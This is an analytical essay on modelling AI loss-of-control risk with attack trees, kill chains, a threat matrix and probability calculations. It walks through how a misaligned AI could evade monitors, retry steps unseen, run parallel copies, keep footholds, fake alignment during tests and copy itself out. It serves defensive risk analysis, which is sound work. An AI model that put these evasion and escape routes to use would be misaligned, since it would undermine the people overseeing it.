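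Mauw and Oostdijk (2005), in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, worked out when this kind of calculation is valid. They define an attack tree's meaning as its attack suite, the set of all attacks it describes. Each attack is a collection of bottom-level steps that together reach the goal. Their example tree of ways to get a free lunch describes six attacks, one of which is to order a meal and leave through the bathroom window. Trees with the same suite are equivalent, even if they look different.

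Passing values up the tree should give the same answer as evaluating each attack in the suite separately. Mauw and Oostdijk show that it does if the order and grouping of the branches make no difference at either gate, and if the AND rule distributes over the OR rule. For cost and skill, the second condition is:

- Cost: x + min(y, z) = min(x + y, x + z)
- Skill: max(x, min(y, z)) = min(max(x, y), max(x, z))

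Both equations always hold. The result is the same whether the attacker chooses between y and z and then combines the choice with x, or compares the two complete attacks.

The cost of defending against every attack fails this test. To stop one attack, the defender only has to block the step that is cheapest to block, so the obvious way to calculate the cost of stopping all attacks is to add up these amounts. Suppose that every attack needs step x and either y or z, and that blocking x costs 3 while blocking y or z costs 4 each. Working up the tree gives 3, the cost of blocking x. Listing the two attacks and adding their costs gives 6, because x is counted twice. The tree can therefore give a reliable figure for the skill an attacker needs but not for the total cost of defence.

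Steps that appear in several places in the tree cause a similar error. In Fila and Wideł's example, someone stealing from a bank account online needs a user name and a password, and one phishing message can obtain both. The bottom-up calculation treats getting each one as a separate task, so it puts the fastest attack at 135 units of time instead of the correct 125. Skill levels avoid this problem because an attack requires only the highest level among its steps, so counting a level 4 step twice still gives 4.

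### Why OR gates differ between attack trees and fault trees

*Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees* (Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga, 2021) shows that attack trees and fault trees are mathematically equivalent in their basic forms. The minimal cut sets of a fault tree correspond to the minimal attacks of an attack tree. The paper's example is a wooden gate, for which both trees have the form "a, or b and c and d together". The gate breaks if the planks rot, or if the hinges are made of iron, the air is humid and enough time passes. An intruder can get through it by cracking the planks, or by dislodging the hinges if the alloy is fragile and the intruder has a crowbar and enough strength.

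Attack trees and fault trees combine probabilities differently at an OR gate. Failures happen at random and several can occur at once, so a fault tree uses the chance that at least one occurs. An attacker picks a branch, so analysts usually want the chance of success on the best one. Budde and colleagues give a tree whose root has a probability of 0.35 as an attack tree and 0.455 as a fault tree. Branches of 0.5 and 0.3 under an OR gate, joined by an AND gate to a step of 0.7, reproduce both figures. The attacker takes the better branch and succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35. If the branches are independent failures, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.3), or 0.65, and 0.65 × 0.7 is 0.455.

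Using the best branch assumes that the attacker gets only one attempt. This is reasonable for an AI whose developer would notice a failed attempt and shut the AI down. If an AI could try both branches without anyone noticing, the fault tree's rule, which gives 0.455, might be more accurate than the attack tree's.

The analyst also has to choose how to combine times at an AND gate. The parts of a machine wear out in parallel, so the time until all of them have failed is the longest of the individual times. A burglar who has to switch off an alarm and quiet a dog does one after the other, so the times add up. An AI running as many copies could work on several steps at once, so the analyst should probably use the longest time for steps that don't depend on one another.

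Budde and colleagues also point out that the probabilities of individual attack steps are very hard to know. This is a good reason to start with skill, because an analyst who can't say how likely a step is to succeed may still be able to say which of two steps is harder.

### A worked example with invented skill levels

Consider an abstract goal that requires both A and B. The levels below are invented and run from 1 (easiest) to 5 (hardest).

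- A: either A1 (level 4) or A2 (level 3)
- B: either B1 (level 5), or B2 (level 2) and B3 (level 4) together

Working upwards:

- A requires min(4, 3) = 3
- B requires min(5, max(2, 4)) = 4
- The goal requires max(3, 4) = 4

The tree describes four attacks. The last column shows what each would cost if the same numbers were prices instead of skill levels.

| Attack | Skill required | Cost, if the numbers were prices |
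|---|---|---|
| A1, B1 | 5 | 9 |
| A1, B2, B3 | 4 | 10 |
| A2, B1 | 5 | 8 |
| A2, B2, B3 | 4 | 9 |

The cheapest attack uses B1, while the two that need the least skill use B2 and B3. A defender who blocked B1 to stop the cheapest attack would not raise the minimum skill an attacker needs.

B3 is the bottleneck, so the level required for the whole goal would rise to 5 if B3 required level 5 and fall to 3 if B3 required only level 3. Blocking A2 would make no difference, because an attacker at level 4 could still carry out A1. A developer whose system had reached level 3 would therefore learn more from testing it on B3 than from testing it again on A. The answer of 4 also depends on the tree including every route, since an unlisted route could lower it.

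Analysts can ask this kind of what-if question formally, using the logic for querying attack trees that *ATM* (2023) presents. In one example, about an attack on a small satellite's communications, the skill required for information gathering and phishing is set at 20 to find the minimum skill that the whole attack would then require. An analyst could use the same kind of query to find how much a new tool that makes one step easier would lower the minimum skill needed to reach the goal.

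### What a single level leaves out

The example treats skill as one quantity, but a takeover would probably require several. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven capabilities relevant to loss of control:

- acting autonomously on plans
- deception
- theory of mind (inferring what people believe and intend)
- situational awareness (using information about itself and its circumstances)
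- evading oversight
- persuasion
- replicating and adapting without help

It notes that experts disagree about which combination, and what level of each, an AI would need.

This list gives the leaves of an attack tree without the gates. If a takeover required all seven capabilities, keeping an AI weak at any one of them would prevent it, but that might not work if some could substitute for others. For instance, an AI that is bad at persuading people might not need to persuade anyone if it could evade their monitoring.

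The missing gates also make it hard to interpret the evidence. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies that bear on eight such properties, using evidence from systems available up to mid-2025. They rated six properties "weakly plausible", meaning that the supporting evidence has significant limitations. They rated autonomous replication "speculative" and situational awareness "weakly implausible". In one passage they describe all eight properties as necessary for loss of control. If that is right, the properties belong under an AND gate, and the evidence for the whole can be no stronger than the evidence for situational awareness. Yet their overall verdict is "weakly plausible". They acknowledge that they did not model how the properties combine, so the verdict is best read as a summary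 of the separate ratings.

The highest-level rule treats ten steps at level 4 as no harder than one, but an agent can be good at every step of a long plan and still lose track of the plan. The analyst can account for this by adding "carries a long plan through" as a separate leaf under the AND gate.

Some requirements concern an AI's access and permissions rather than its skills. The International AI Safety Report distinguishes access, such as a connection to the internet or to cloud computing, from permissions, such as authority to run code or make payments. A customer service chatbot without access to cloud computing has fewer opportunities to copy itself than a system with that access, even if both run on the same model. This is one reason Touzet and colleagues regard capability scores as an input to a risk model, not its output.

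Access fits into the tree as a leaf with a yes-or-no value, like special equipment. It often belongs under an OR gate, because an operator may grant it or the AI may obtain it some other way. Only the second option takes skill, so the AI can need less skill if an operator grants access. Money and computing power are better treated as amounts that add up under an AND gate, although several steps can sometimes share the same hardware.

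Help from people or other AI systems also lowers the requirement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes loss-of-control scenarios, accidental or intentional, that involve one or more AI systems. People might help an AI out of malice, or because they have become attached to it and think its restrictions are wrong. If a person carried out B3 in the worked example, the AI would need only level 3. Several AI systems could also divide the steps, with one having the skill for A and another the skill for B. An analyst who tested each system separately would miss this possibility. To include it, the analyst would need to apply the levels to the group and add coordination as a further step.

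Analysts who build an attack tree assume that the attacker wants to reach the goal. The International AI Safety Report treats an AI's propensity to use its capabilities against human control as a separate condition. A required level of 4 therefore describes only what an AI at that level could do if it tried.

### Minimal capability profiles

The analyst can give each step a capability profile instead of a single number. The profile lists the level of each capability and any access the step requires. A profile is sufficient if an AI with those levels and that access could complete at least one attack. It is minimal if lowering any level or removing any access would leave no attack possible. The analyst can then describe what a takeover needs as a list of minimal profiles.

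Fila and Wideł developed a general method for handling several quantities at once. It keeps the quantities separate, because they found it cumbersome to convert everything to one scale, such as money, when analysts often rate things like technical skill only as low, medium or high. The method discards any option that is dominated, meaning that another option is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) applies the same idea to an attacker who wants to do a lot of damage at low cost. The remaining attacks form a Pareto front, which shows the most damage an attacker could do on any given budget. A list of minimal profiles similarly shows what an AI with any given mix of abilities could do.

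Suppose the skill in the earlier example consists of two capabilities, X and Y. The values are again invented, and at each step the higher of the two equals the original level.

| Step | Level of X | Level of Y | Requires special access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4 | 1 | No |
| A2 | 1 | 3 | No |
| B1 | 5 | 1 | No |
| B2 | 2 | 1 | No |
| B3 | 1 | 4 | Yes |

At an AND gate, the analyst takes the higher level of each capability separately, so B2 and B3 together require X2, Y4 and the special access. At an OR gate, the analyst keeps both branches unless one dominates the other. Here neither does, so there are two ways to achieve A and two ways to achieve B. Combining them gives four profiles:

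- A1 with B1: X5, Y1
- A1 with B2 and B3: X4, Y4, with access
- A2 with B1: X5, Y3
- A2 with B2 and B3: X2, Y4, with access

The second profile is unnecessary because the fourth requires less of X and no more of anything else. The third is unnecessary because the first requires less of Y. This leaves two minimal profiles: X5 with Y1, and X2 with Y4 and access.

The single-level calculation gave 4, which is correct for the second of these profiles but misses the first. A1 allows an AI that is excellent at X and poor at Y to reach the goal, but the calculation made A1 look irrelevant because A2 required a lower level. An AI with X4 and Y3 also has a top level of 4, but it can't reach the goal because it can do neither B1 nor B3. It is one level short on both routes, which a developer would want to know before training the AI's successor.

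The profiles also show how access and outside help change the requirement.

| Situation | Minimal levels for the AI | Lowest single level |
|---|---|---|
| The AI works alone and has the special access | X5, Y1; or X2, Y4 | 4 |
| The AI works alone without the access | X5, Y1 | 5 |
| Someone else carries out B3 | X4, Y1; or X2, Y3 | 3 |

Withholding access raises the required capability by one level, but only for AIs that are better at Y. An AI with X5 doesn't need the access. If an accomplice carries out step B3, an AI with X4 and Y3 can then reach the goal by either of two routes, although its own abilities haven't changed.

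To evaluate a particular system, a developer could delete every step that exceeds the system's measured capabilities and check whether the goal is still reachable. Mauw and Oostdijk found that pruning a tree this way doesn't always give the same result as filtering the complete attacks. The results do match for an upper limit on skill, because an attack stays within the limit only if all of its steps do.

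Finding realistic values is the hard part. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports no clear consensus on which capabilities an AI would need to cause loss of control, which smaller abilities make them up, or at what level they become dangerous. Several AI companies have set thresholds for related capabilities, such as automating AI research, but did not define them in terms of loss of control. An analyst could still draw the tree and enter a range for each level, which would at least show which of the uncertain values affect the answer. In the worked example, if the only system of interest already has X4, there is no need to determine whether B2 requires X2 or X3.

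The analyst also has to keep the number of capabilities small, because seven capabilities with five levels each allow 78,125 profiles, and nobody could test an AI against more than a few of them. Capabilities may interact within a single step, for example if strong planning makes up for weak persuasion. One profile can't represent that, so the analyst has to split the step into two versions under an OR gate, each with its own levels.

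## What would a kill chain for a misaligned AI look like, and does stopping one step stop the rest?

An attack tree shows which abilities a takeover needs, and a kill chain adds the order in which an AI would use them. If an attacker must complete every stage, it seems that defenders need to stop only one.

### Bostrom's four phases

Bostrom described an early staged model of a takeover in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists four phases:

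1. Pre-criticality: researchers build a seed AI, which becomes increasingly helpful at improving itself.
2. Recursive self-improvement: the AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement, and its intelligence rises explosively.
3. Covert preparation: the AI makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and escapes from human control if it needs to.
4. Overt implementation: the AI carries out the plan, perhaps killing humans at the outset so that they can't oppose it.

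Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would be particularly useful to the AI along the way: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, making money and improving its own intelligence. He counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do together. The AI might not need all six at the start. If it were very good at AI research, it could use that ability to build the social skills it lacked. So defenders can't assume a late phase is safe just because the AI doesn't yet have the skills for it.

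Defenders have few good opportunities to stop this kill chain. Developers can watch the first two phases, but an AI with harmful goals may look much like one with safe goals while both improve at their work. The last two phases are the treacherous turn, so the AI's intentions become visible only once it expects to win.

In a review that the summary quotes, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objects to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. He points out that brains grew far more during evolution before humans appeared than they did with humans, and that the earlier growth brought no such gain in power. If he is right, an AI might complete the second phase and still be unable to carry out the fourth.

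### A threat matrix for AI agents

*A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI* (Gigurtsis, 2026) covers a much smaller part of the process in more detail. It treats the AI as an insider threat, like an employee who abuses their access.

Hutchins and colleagues urge defenders to move their detection and blocking to the early stages of an attack, before an intruder is inside the network. An AI agent that a company has deployed on its own network is already inside, so some of those early stages do not exist.

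Gigurtsis borrows the layout of MITRE ATT&CK. The entry for each technique describes what current agents can do, lists the evidence and suggests safeguards. It also has one of four grades:

- Full: agents have completed the technique from end to end.
- Partial: agents have performed part of it.
- Theoretical: the literature proposes it as a possibility.
- Proposed: Gigurtsis himself proposes it.

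The table counts the entries under each tactic.

| Tactic | What the agent is trying to do | Full | Partial | Theoretical | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Learn about itself, its surroundings and its oversight | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defence evasion | Get past logs, safety filters and human reviewers | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Resource acquisition | Obtain money, computing power or human help | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
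| Exfiltration | Copy itself or valuable data to the outside | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Replication | Run copies of itself on other computers | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Persistence | Keep running despite attempts to remove it | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The tactics are roughly in order of escalation, but they can overlap, and not every one is always necessary. Gigurtsis notes that an agent must steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, if its developer keeps them private. If the weights are public, the agent can skip this step.

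He makes three assumptions about the agent. First, it actively pursues goals that conflict with its developer's intent, however it came to have them. Second, it has no fixed set of permissions or tools, so a technique applies only if the agent has the access that technique requires. Third, it is at least as capable as the best current models. He leaves the developer's security measures vague to cover both lightly and heavily protected systems.

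The grades are a rough guide at best. Most rest on experiments in controlled settings, often where researchers had told the agent to do the thing they were testing, so they are weak evidence of what an agent would do unprompted. Many of the evaluations were at least a year old when Gigurtsis published the matrix in March 2026, and he warns that newer models probably do considerably better. He recommends regrading the techniques after every major release.

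The "partial" grade also covers a very wide range. One technique is graded partial although agents show "near-zero success" at it, while another with scores near 0 percent is graded theoretical. Even full grades for every technique would not show that one agent could carry them out in sequence. Researchers can test that more directly by giving an agent a whole simulated network to attack.

The matrix is one practitioner's first version, without independent validation, and Gigurtsis says it isn't exhaustive. It also stops well short of takeover, ending with an AI that copies itself without help and runs on computers nobody is monitoring. In Bostrom's terms, that is still covert preparation. Such an AI would have escaped its developer but would not yet have decisive power over anyone.

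### The claim that one break is enough

The steps of a military kill chain depend on one another, and Hutchins and colleagues based a defensive strategy on this dependence. "Just one mitigation breaks the chain and thwarts the adversary," they write, and they conclude that even well-funded intruders have no inherent advantage.

However, they don't recommend relying on a single barrier. Their table lists the seven stages down the side and six kinds of response across the top: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. The more of the table a defender can fill in, the better the defence will withstand an intruder who changes methods. They also say that after blocking an attack, analysts should work out what its later stages would have been, since the next attack may arrive by another route.

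Their main evidence is a series of three attempts to break into Lockheed Martin in March 2009. On 3 March, the company's security team detected a suspicious attachment in an e-mail about an aeronautics conference. The attachment would have exploited a known but unpatched weakness in Adobe's software to install a backdoor, which would have contacted an outside server. A second e-mail, about a missile defence conference, came the next day. It had the same sender address, exploit and backdoor, and the defenders used these repeated features to block it.

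The third e-mail, on 23 March, had a new sender, new recipients and a new subject, celebrities without makeup. Its attachment exploited a weakness in PowerPoint that Microsoft did not yet know about. But the intruders had kept the backdoor, the outside server and part of their delivery route. The defenders stopped the e-mail on delivery, even though they had no specific defence against the new exploit.

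This is good evidence that defenders can learn from an intruder who keeps coming back. It is much weaker evidence about how often defenders succeed, because Hutchins and colleagues chose the case to illustrate their method and companies can't report intrusions they fail to notice. Their claim also holds only if defenders introduce countermeasures faster than the intruder changes methods. Intruders reuse tools to save money, which helps defenders, but an AI that could write new tools cheaply would have less reason to reuse old ones. MITRE claims only that understanding the kill chain gives defenders more opportunities to discover and respond to an attack.

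### What retries do to the odds

If an attack has seven independent steps that each succeed 80 percent of the time, the chance of completing all seven at the first attempt is 0.8⁷, or about 21 percent. Real steps may well not be independent. But under this assumption, an attacker who is good at every step still fails about four times out of five, which seems to give the defender a large advantage.

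If the attacker can retry each step once, a step fails only if both tries fail, which happens 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, of the time. The chance of completing the chain rises to 0.96⁷, or about 75 percent. If the attacker instead gets ten independent attempts at the whole chain, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.21)¹⁰, or about 90 percent.

| What the attacker gets | Chance of completing the chain |
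|---|---|
| One attempt | 21% |
| Two attempts, starting again from step 1 | 38% |
| One retry at each step, without losing its place | 75% |
| Ten attempts, each starting from step 1 | 90% |

The attacker makes a similar number of tries in the two middle rows, at most 14 in either case. It does twice as well in the second of them because a failure at step 6 doesn't send it back to step 1. A defender who can't prevent retries can therefore still gain a lot by forcing the attacker to start over.

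Blocking one step is enough to break the chain only if the barrier holds every time, and real barriers sometimes fail. Suppose a new safeguard stops nine out of ten attempts that would otherwise get through one step, cutting that step's success rate from 80 to 8 percent. A single attempt at the whole chain then has a 2 percent chance of success, but the chance of at least one success rises to 19 percent over ten attempts and 88 percent over 100.

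### What retries cost the attacker

These calculations ignore the time each retry takes and the chance that it attracts attention. If defenders notice and shut the AI down, it loses its remaining attempts as well as the current one.

Suppose that the attacker can retry each step indefinitely, but that every visible try has a chance c of leading to a permanent shutdown. If a try succeeds with probability p, the chance of eventually getting through the step is:

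- if only failed tries are visible: p / [1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)]
- if every try is visible: p(1 − c) / [1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)]

In both cases, the top line is the chance that a try succeeds without a shutdown, and the bottom line is the chance that it settles the matter one way or the other. Raising the result to the seventh power gives the chance of completing the chain. With p at 80 percent, the results are:

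| Chance that a visible try leads to shutdown | Chain completed if only failures are visible | Chain completed if every try is visible |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 84% | 40% |
| 30% | 60% | 5% |
| 50% | 44% | 0.3% |
| 100% | 21% | 0% |

Catching only failed attempts can never bring the attacker's chances below 21 percent, which is the chance of succeeding at every step on the first try. Catching successful steps as well is far more effective. A 10 percent chance of shutdown on every try protects slightly better than a 50 percent chance on failures alone. This supports the advice of Hutchins and colleagues to place detection along the whole chain, but the reason here is that seven mediocre detectors can protect better than one good barrier, rather than the one-break claim.

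### When the defender keeps the advantage

The calculation with shutdowns holds only if defenders see the attempts, respond before the next ones, and can undo whatever the AI has already done.

Visibility is the most contested. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes monitoring AI systems with a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of approaching threats. The monitors would watch for seven indicators, including deception and unauthorised attempts to acquire resources. At level 0 of the paper's scale, nobody has observed any of these indicators. At level 1 they appear only in research, and at level 2 there are isolated incidents in deployed systems or several research findings that point to the same indicator. At level 5 control mechanisms have fundamentally failed and corrective measures no longer work. The paper expects loss of control to emerge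 gradually, which would give people time to intervene.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of superintelligence, describes the opposite scenario in *What’s an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* It expects a superintelligent AI to prolong Bostrom's covert phase until it is confident that a first strike would succeed. Anything the AI did openly before then would probably be meant to cause chaos or distract people. Such an AI could get through most of a kill chain while the warning level stayed low, because that level rises with the incidents people observe.

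The two expectations concern AIs of very different ability, and retries matter much less for the second. An AI that cannot risk failing publicly gives up most of its chances to try again, so it needs to be extremely reliable at each step. With a 99 percent chance of success per step, it would complete seven steps without a retry 93 percent of the time. Defenders can hope to learn from failed attempts mainly when an AI is capable enough to try but not capable enough to succeed the first time.

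Speed matters because software can retry a step much faster than people can investigate. Suppose each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success. If an agent tries once a minute and the security team takes an hour to respond, the agent has a 95 percent chance of succeeding before the team responds. If the system locks automatically after three failures, the chance falls to 14 percent. The lock can work without recognising an attack because it only has to block further attempts until someone investigates.

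Some steps also do lasting harm by themselves, so stopping the chain at step 6 prevents step 7 but doesn't undo any harm the first five steps did. If an AI makes an unauthorised payment, the bank can reverse it and put the defender roughly back where they started, but if the AI sends confidential files to an outsider, the outsider still has them even if the defender catches it a minute later.

### Copies, parallel routes and footholds

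Human intruders also retry, but an AI could run many copies of itself. Suppose that ten copies each attempt the seven-step chain once, and that defenders notice half of all failures. If the copies go one after another and defenders shut them all down after the first failure they notice, the chance that one succeeds is about 35 percent. The chance rises to 90 percent if the copies all start at once and finish before anyone can respond, or if defenders shut down only the copy they caught. An operator who finds one misbehaving agent would therefore be wise to suspend every agent that runs on the same model, at least until the cause is clear. The copies do share the same weaknesses, so they would probably do worse than ten independent attackers.

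Parallel routes have a similar effect. Give the attacker two independent routes through each of the seven stages, each with an 80 percent chance, and let it try the second if the first fails. The numbers are the same as for one retry per step, so it completes the chain 75 percent of the time. There are now 14 routes, and the effect of blocking some of them depends greatly on where they are:

| What the defender blocks | Chance of completing the chain |
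|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% |
| One route at one stage | 63% |
| One route at every stage (seven in all) | 21% |
| Both routes at one stage (two in all) | 0% |

Stopping one step stops the rest only if every route passes through that step and the barrier holds for as long as the attacker can keep trying. A list of stages can't show whether these conditions hold. The analyst needs an attack tree for each stage, or at least a list of the ways to complete it, and should look for the stage with the fewest. Even then, a route may bypass a stage. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) concerns AI companies that use AI systems to automate their own research. An AI that could pass its goals on to its successor while doing this research might not need to copy itself to an outside computer, in which case a barrier against copying would not stop it.

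A foothold is a position that the attacker keeps after a failure, such as a hidden backdoor or a copy on a computer that the developer doesn't control. It lets the attacker resume from the middle of the chain instead of the beginning, which accounts for the difference between 38 and 75 percent above. Gigurtsis also expects containment to become fundamentally harder once an agent runs on computers it controls, because some of the remaining safeguards would need several organisations or a whole industry to work together. A strong barrier is therefore probably more useful at the last step before a lasting foothold than at any later step.

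### From kill chains to kill webs

The US military has worried about the same problem from the attacker's side. Heather Penney's *Scale, Scope, Speed & Survivability* (2023), a policy paper for the Mitchell Institute, describes how China studied the way American forces find and strike targets and developed countermeasures against every step. China's strategy of "system destruction" includes jamming communications and attacking sensors so that American forces can't complete their kill chains. This is the one-break strategy of Hutchins and colleagues on a much larger scale, and Penney warns that the United States could lose a war because of it.

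Part of her answer is to stop depending on a single chain. In a "kill web", many sensors, weapons and communication links can replace one another. If an enemy destroys the radar tracking a ship, another sensor can take over. The Mitchell Institute's *Critical Attributes that Create a Kill Chain Advantage* (2023) adds that many paths make an attack harder to predict and let a force run more attacks at once. Laird and Timperlake (2018), in *Preparing for the High End Fight*, had already contrasted the linear kill chain with the kill web after discussions with Rear Admiral Manazir, who had been responsible for the US Navy's warfare systems.

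DARPA's *ACK* (Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs) programme aims to help commanders put such webs together during a battle. Its software would work somewhat like an online marketplace. A commander who needs an effect would receive offers from the units that can provide it, and could quickly replace a unit that is lost. The obstacles DARPA lists are that commanders often don't know what other parts of the armed forces have available, that those units have their own missions, and that someone has to compare the options quickly.

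A capable AI would have the same reason to prepare alternatives, and might find some of these obstacles easier to overcome, since copies of one model could share a plan and take over one another's tasks. But Penney warns that kill webs will be complex and hard to manage at speed, and that their networks will remain vulnerable to attack. Copies of an AI that divided up the work would also have to communicate, and defenders could try to detect or cut off that communication.

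Penney also wants more aircraft such as the F-35 and B-21, which can find and attack a target on their own when communications fail. The AI equivalent would be a single agent that could carry out every step alone. Cutting its links to other agents would not stop it, so defenders would have to detect or block the agent itself.

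## Can the probabilities of the steps be multiplied?

The calculations for the seven-step kill chain multiplied the chances of the steps as if the steps were independent. Published estimates of the risk of losing control of AI often do the same. One of the most detailed, a June 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, combines a bow-tie, a fault tree and an event tree. It puts a number on every part and arrives at a 12.8 percent chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070.

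### A bow-tie with numbers

The left side of the bow-tie has six threats, each with two or three barriers. The researchers calculate the probability of each path by multiplying the probability of the threat by the chance that each of its barriers fails. The table shows their central values, with the product for each path in the last column.

| Threat | Probability of the threat (range) | Barriers, with the chance that each fails | Path |
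|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | 15% (10–20%) | Containment 60%; limits on computing power and model size 40%; scalable alignment 45% | 1.6% |
| Power-seeking | 18% (12–25%) | Safety tests and audits 50%; international governance 55%; limits on computing power and model size 40% | 2.0% |
| Deceptive alignment | 20% (15–30%) | Corrigibility training 60%; interpretability and monitoring 50%; scalable alignment 45% | 2.7% |
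| Lock-in of the wrong values | 12% (8–18%) | Oversight and value updates 55%; interpretability and monitoring 50%; scalable alignment 45% | 1.5% |
| Subverted shutdown | 14% (10–20%) | Hardware failsafe 65%; spare kill switches 60%; limits on computing power and model size 40% | 2.2% |
| Malicious misuse | 10% (5–15%) | Access control and licensing 45%; international governance 55% | 2.5% |

Deceptive alignment means an AI only pretends to have the goals its developers want. Scalable alignment covers training methods meant to keep working as AI becomes more capable. Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to accept correction, and interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model.

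The six paths add up to about 12.4 percent. The researchers add them because they treat the threats as mutually exclusive. Using the OR formula would lower the total by only about half a percentage point.

To allow for uncertainty, they gave each input a triangular distribution, which makes the central value the most likely and the ends of the range the least likely. Each barrier's failure rate could be up to 10 percentage points above or below its central value. They then drew a random value for every input, calculated the total, and repeated this 1,000 times. The median was 12.8 percent, and 90 percent of the results lay between 11.3 and 14.4 percent.

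Many of the inputs are less well supported than this precision suggests. The researchers had no published failure rate for containment, so they inferred a range of 50 to 70 percent, partly from accounts of a role-playing game in which one person plays an AI and tries to persuade another to release it.

### Why is the interval so narrow?

The interval is narrow mostly because every input is drawn independently, though the researchers describe it as a sign of robustness. The left side has 23 inputs: six threats and 17 barriers. In any one run, some are high and others low, and the differences largely cancel, much as the total of 23 dice is nearly always close to its average.

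Real uncertainty about AI doesn't cancel like this. If alignment turns out to be harder than people expect, deceptive alignment becomes more likely and several barriers against it weaken. The four rows below use the same published ranges.

| How the inputs vary | Chance of losing control |
|---|---|
| Every input independently, as reported (90% interval) | 11.3–14.4% |
| All inputs rising and falling together (90% interval) | 6.4–23.5% |
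| Only the six threats, all at their lowest or all at their highest | 8.2–17.9% |
| Every input at its lowest or its highest | 4.3–30.1% |

The third row comes from the researchers' own sensitivity test. Moving the six threats together, and leaving all 17 barriers alone, already takes the result well outside the 90 percent interval. (Independent draws from the published ranges should in fact give an interval of about 11 to 15 percent, so the reported one is slightly narrower than it ought to be.)

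Running the simulation 1,000,000 times would only locate the edges of the same narrow interval more precisely. The interval also leaves out any doubt about whether these are the right six threats.

### What does the severity score measure?

The right side of the bow-tie has six consequences, from infrastructure collapse to human extinction, with severity ratings between 7 and 10. Each has two or three barriers of its own. The researchers report an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10, with a 90 percent interval of 1.75 to 1.96. In the abstract, they describe this score as conditional on losing control, and they conclude that mitigation works in most scenarios.

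The paper's methods section describes a different quantity. For each of six consequences, it multiplies the probability of losing control by the chance that the barriers against that consequence fail and by the consequence's severity, then adds the results. With the central inputs, the sum is about 14 before multiplying by the probability of losing control and 1.8 afterwards. The reported 1.85 is therefore the unconditional score. It is low largely because the model includes an 87 percent chance that humans never lose control.

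The conditional score would be about 14, above the maximum of 10 on the 1-to-10 scale. The sum can exceed 10 because several consequences can occur at once, and their ratings add up to 52. So neither version supports the claim that the harm would be low to moderate if humans lost control.

The interval for the severity score is also narrower than expected. The score is a product that includes the probability of losing control, so its relative uncertainty should be at least as large as that probability's. But the reported interval extends about 12 percent either side of the median for the probability and only about 6 percent for severity. One explanation is that the severity runs used a fixed probability of losing control.

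### When safeguards fail together

Drawing the inputs independently makes the interval too narrow. Multiplying the barriers' failure rates relies on a separate assumption, that the barriers fail independently, and can make the central estimate too low as well.

Suppose a threat has a 20 percent chance of occurring and faces three barriers that each fail half the time. If the barriers fail independently, the probability that the threat occurs and gets past all three is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5 percent. If they always fail together, the second and third barriers add no protection, and the probability is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percent.

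The same correction applies to the whole bow-tie. If barrier failures on each path overlapped as much as their rates allow, only the best barrier on each path would count, and the six paths would add up to about 38 percent instead of 12.4 percent. This is an extreme case, but for barriers that share weaknesses, assuming independence is the opposite extreme.

Engineers often use the beta-factor model for cases in between. It splits each safeguard's failures into those with a cause of their own and those with a common cause that disables all the safeguards at once. Beta (β) is the common share. If each of three safeguards fails with probability Q, the chance that all three fail is approximately:

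P = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]³

Suppose each of three safeguards fails 10 percent of the time, and a tenth of those failures are shared by all three. Shared failures then disable all three 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, of the time. Separate failures happen together 0.09³, or about 0.07 percent, of the time. All three safeguards therefore fail together about 1 percent of the time, ten times as often as the 0.1 percent that independence would give.

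| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance that all three safeguards fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 10% |

Adding more safeguards of the same kind hardly helps. With β at 10 percent, a fourth safeguard lowers the chance of total failure from 1.07 to 1.01 percent, and adding more can never bring it below 1 percent. Removing the common cause, or adding a safeguard it does not affect, would reduce it much more.

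A small β matters most when the safeguards are good. If the three barriers that each fail half the time share a tenth of their failures, the probability of the path rises only from 2.5 to about 3 percent, because poor barriers often fail together by coincidence. The barriers in the June bow-tie are also poor, with central failure rates of 40 to 65 percent, so its 12.8 percent estimate would change substantially only if they shared a large part of their failures.

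### What would make AI safeguards fail together?

A deceptive AI is the clearest common cause. If it can tell when it is being tested, it may behave well in a safety audit, in training meant to make it corrigible, and under monitoring. These appear as separate barriers in the bow-tie, but all three depend on the AI behaving as it would if nobody were checking.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined how far such overlaps extend. They start from defence in depth, the practice of stacking several safeguards in case some fail. Ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but once in ten if their failures were perfectly correlated.

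Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. One condition is a sudden jump in capabilities, which could defeat methods that worked on weaker systems. Another is that developers won't or can't accept the "safety tax", the cost or loss of performance that a safe system entails. A company in a hurry might drop several safeguards for this one reason. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the techniques share many failure modes, but that these differ enough between techniques to make some combinations worthwhile.

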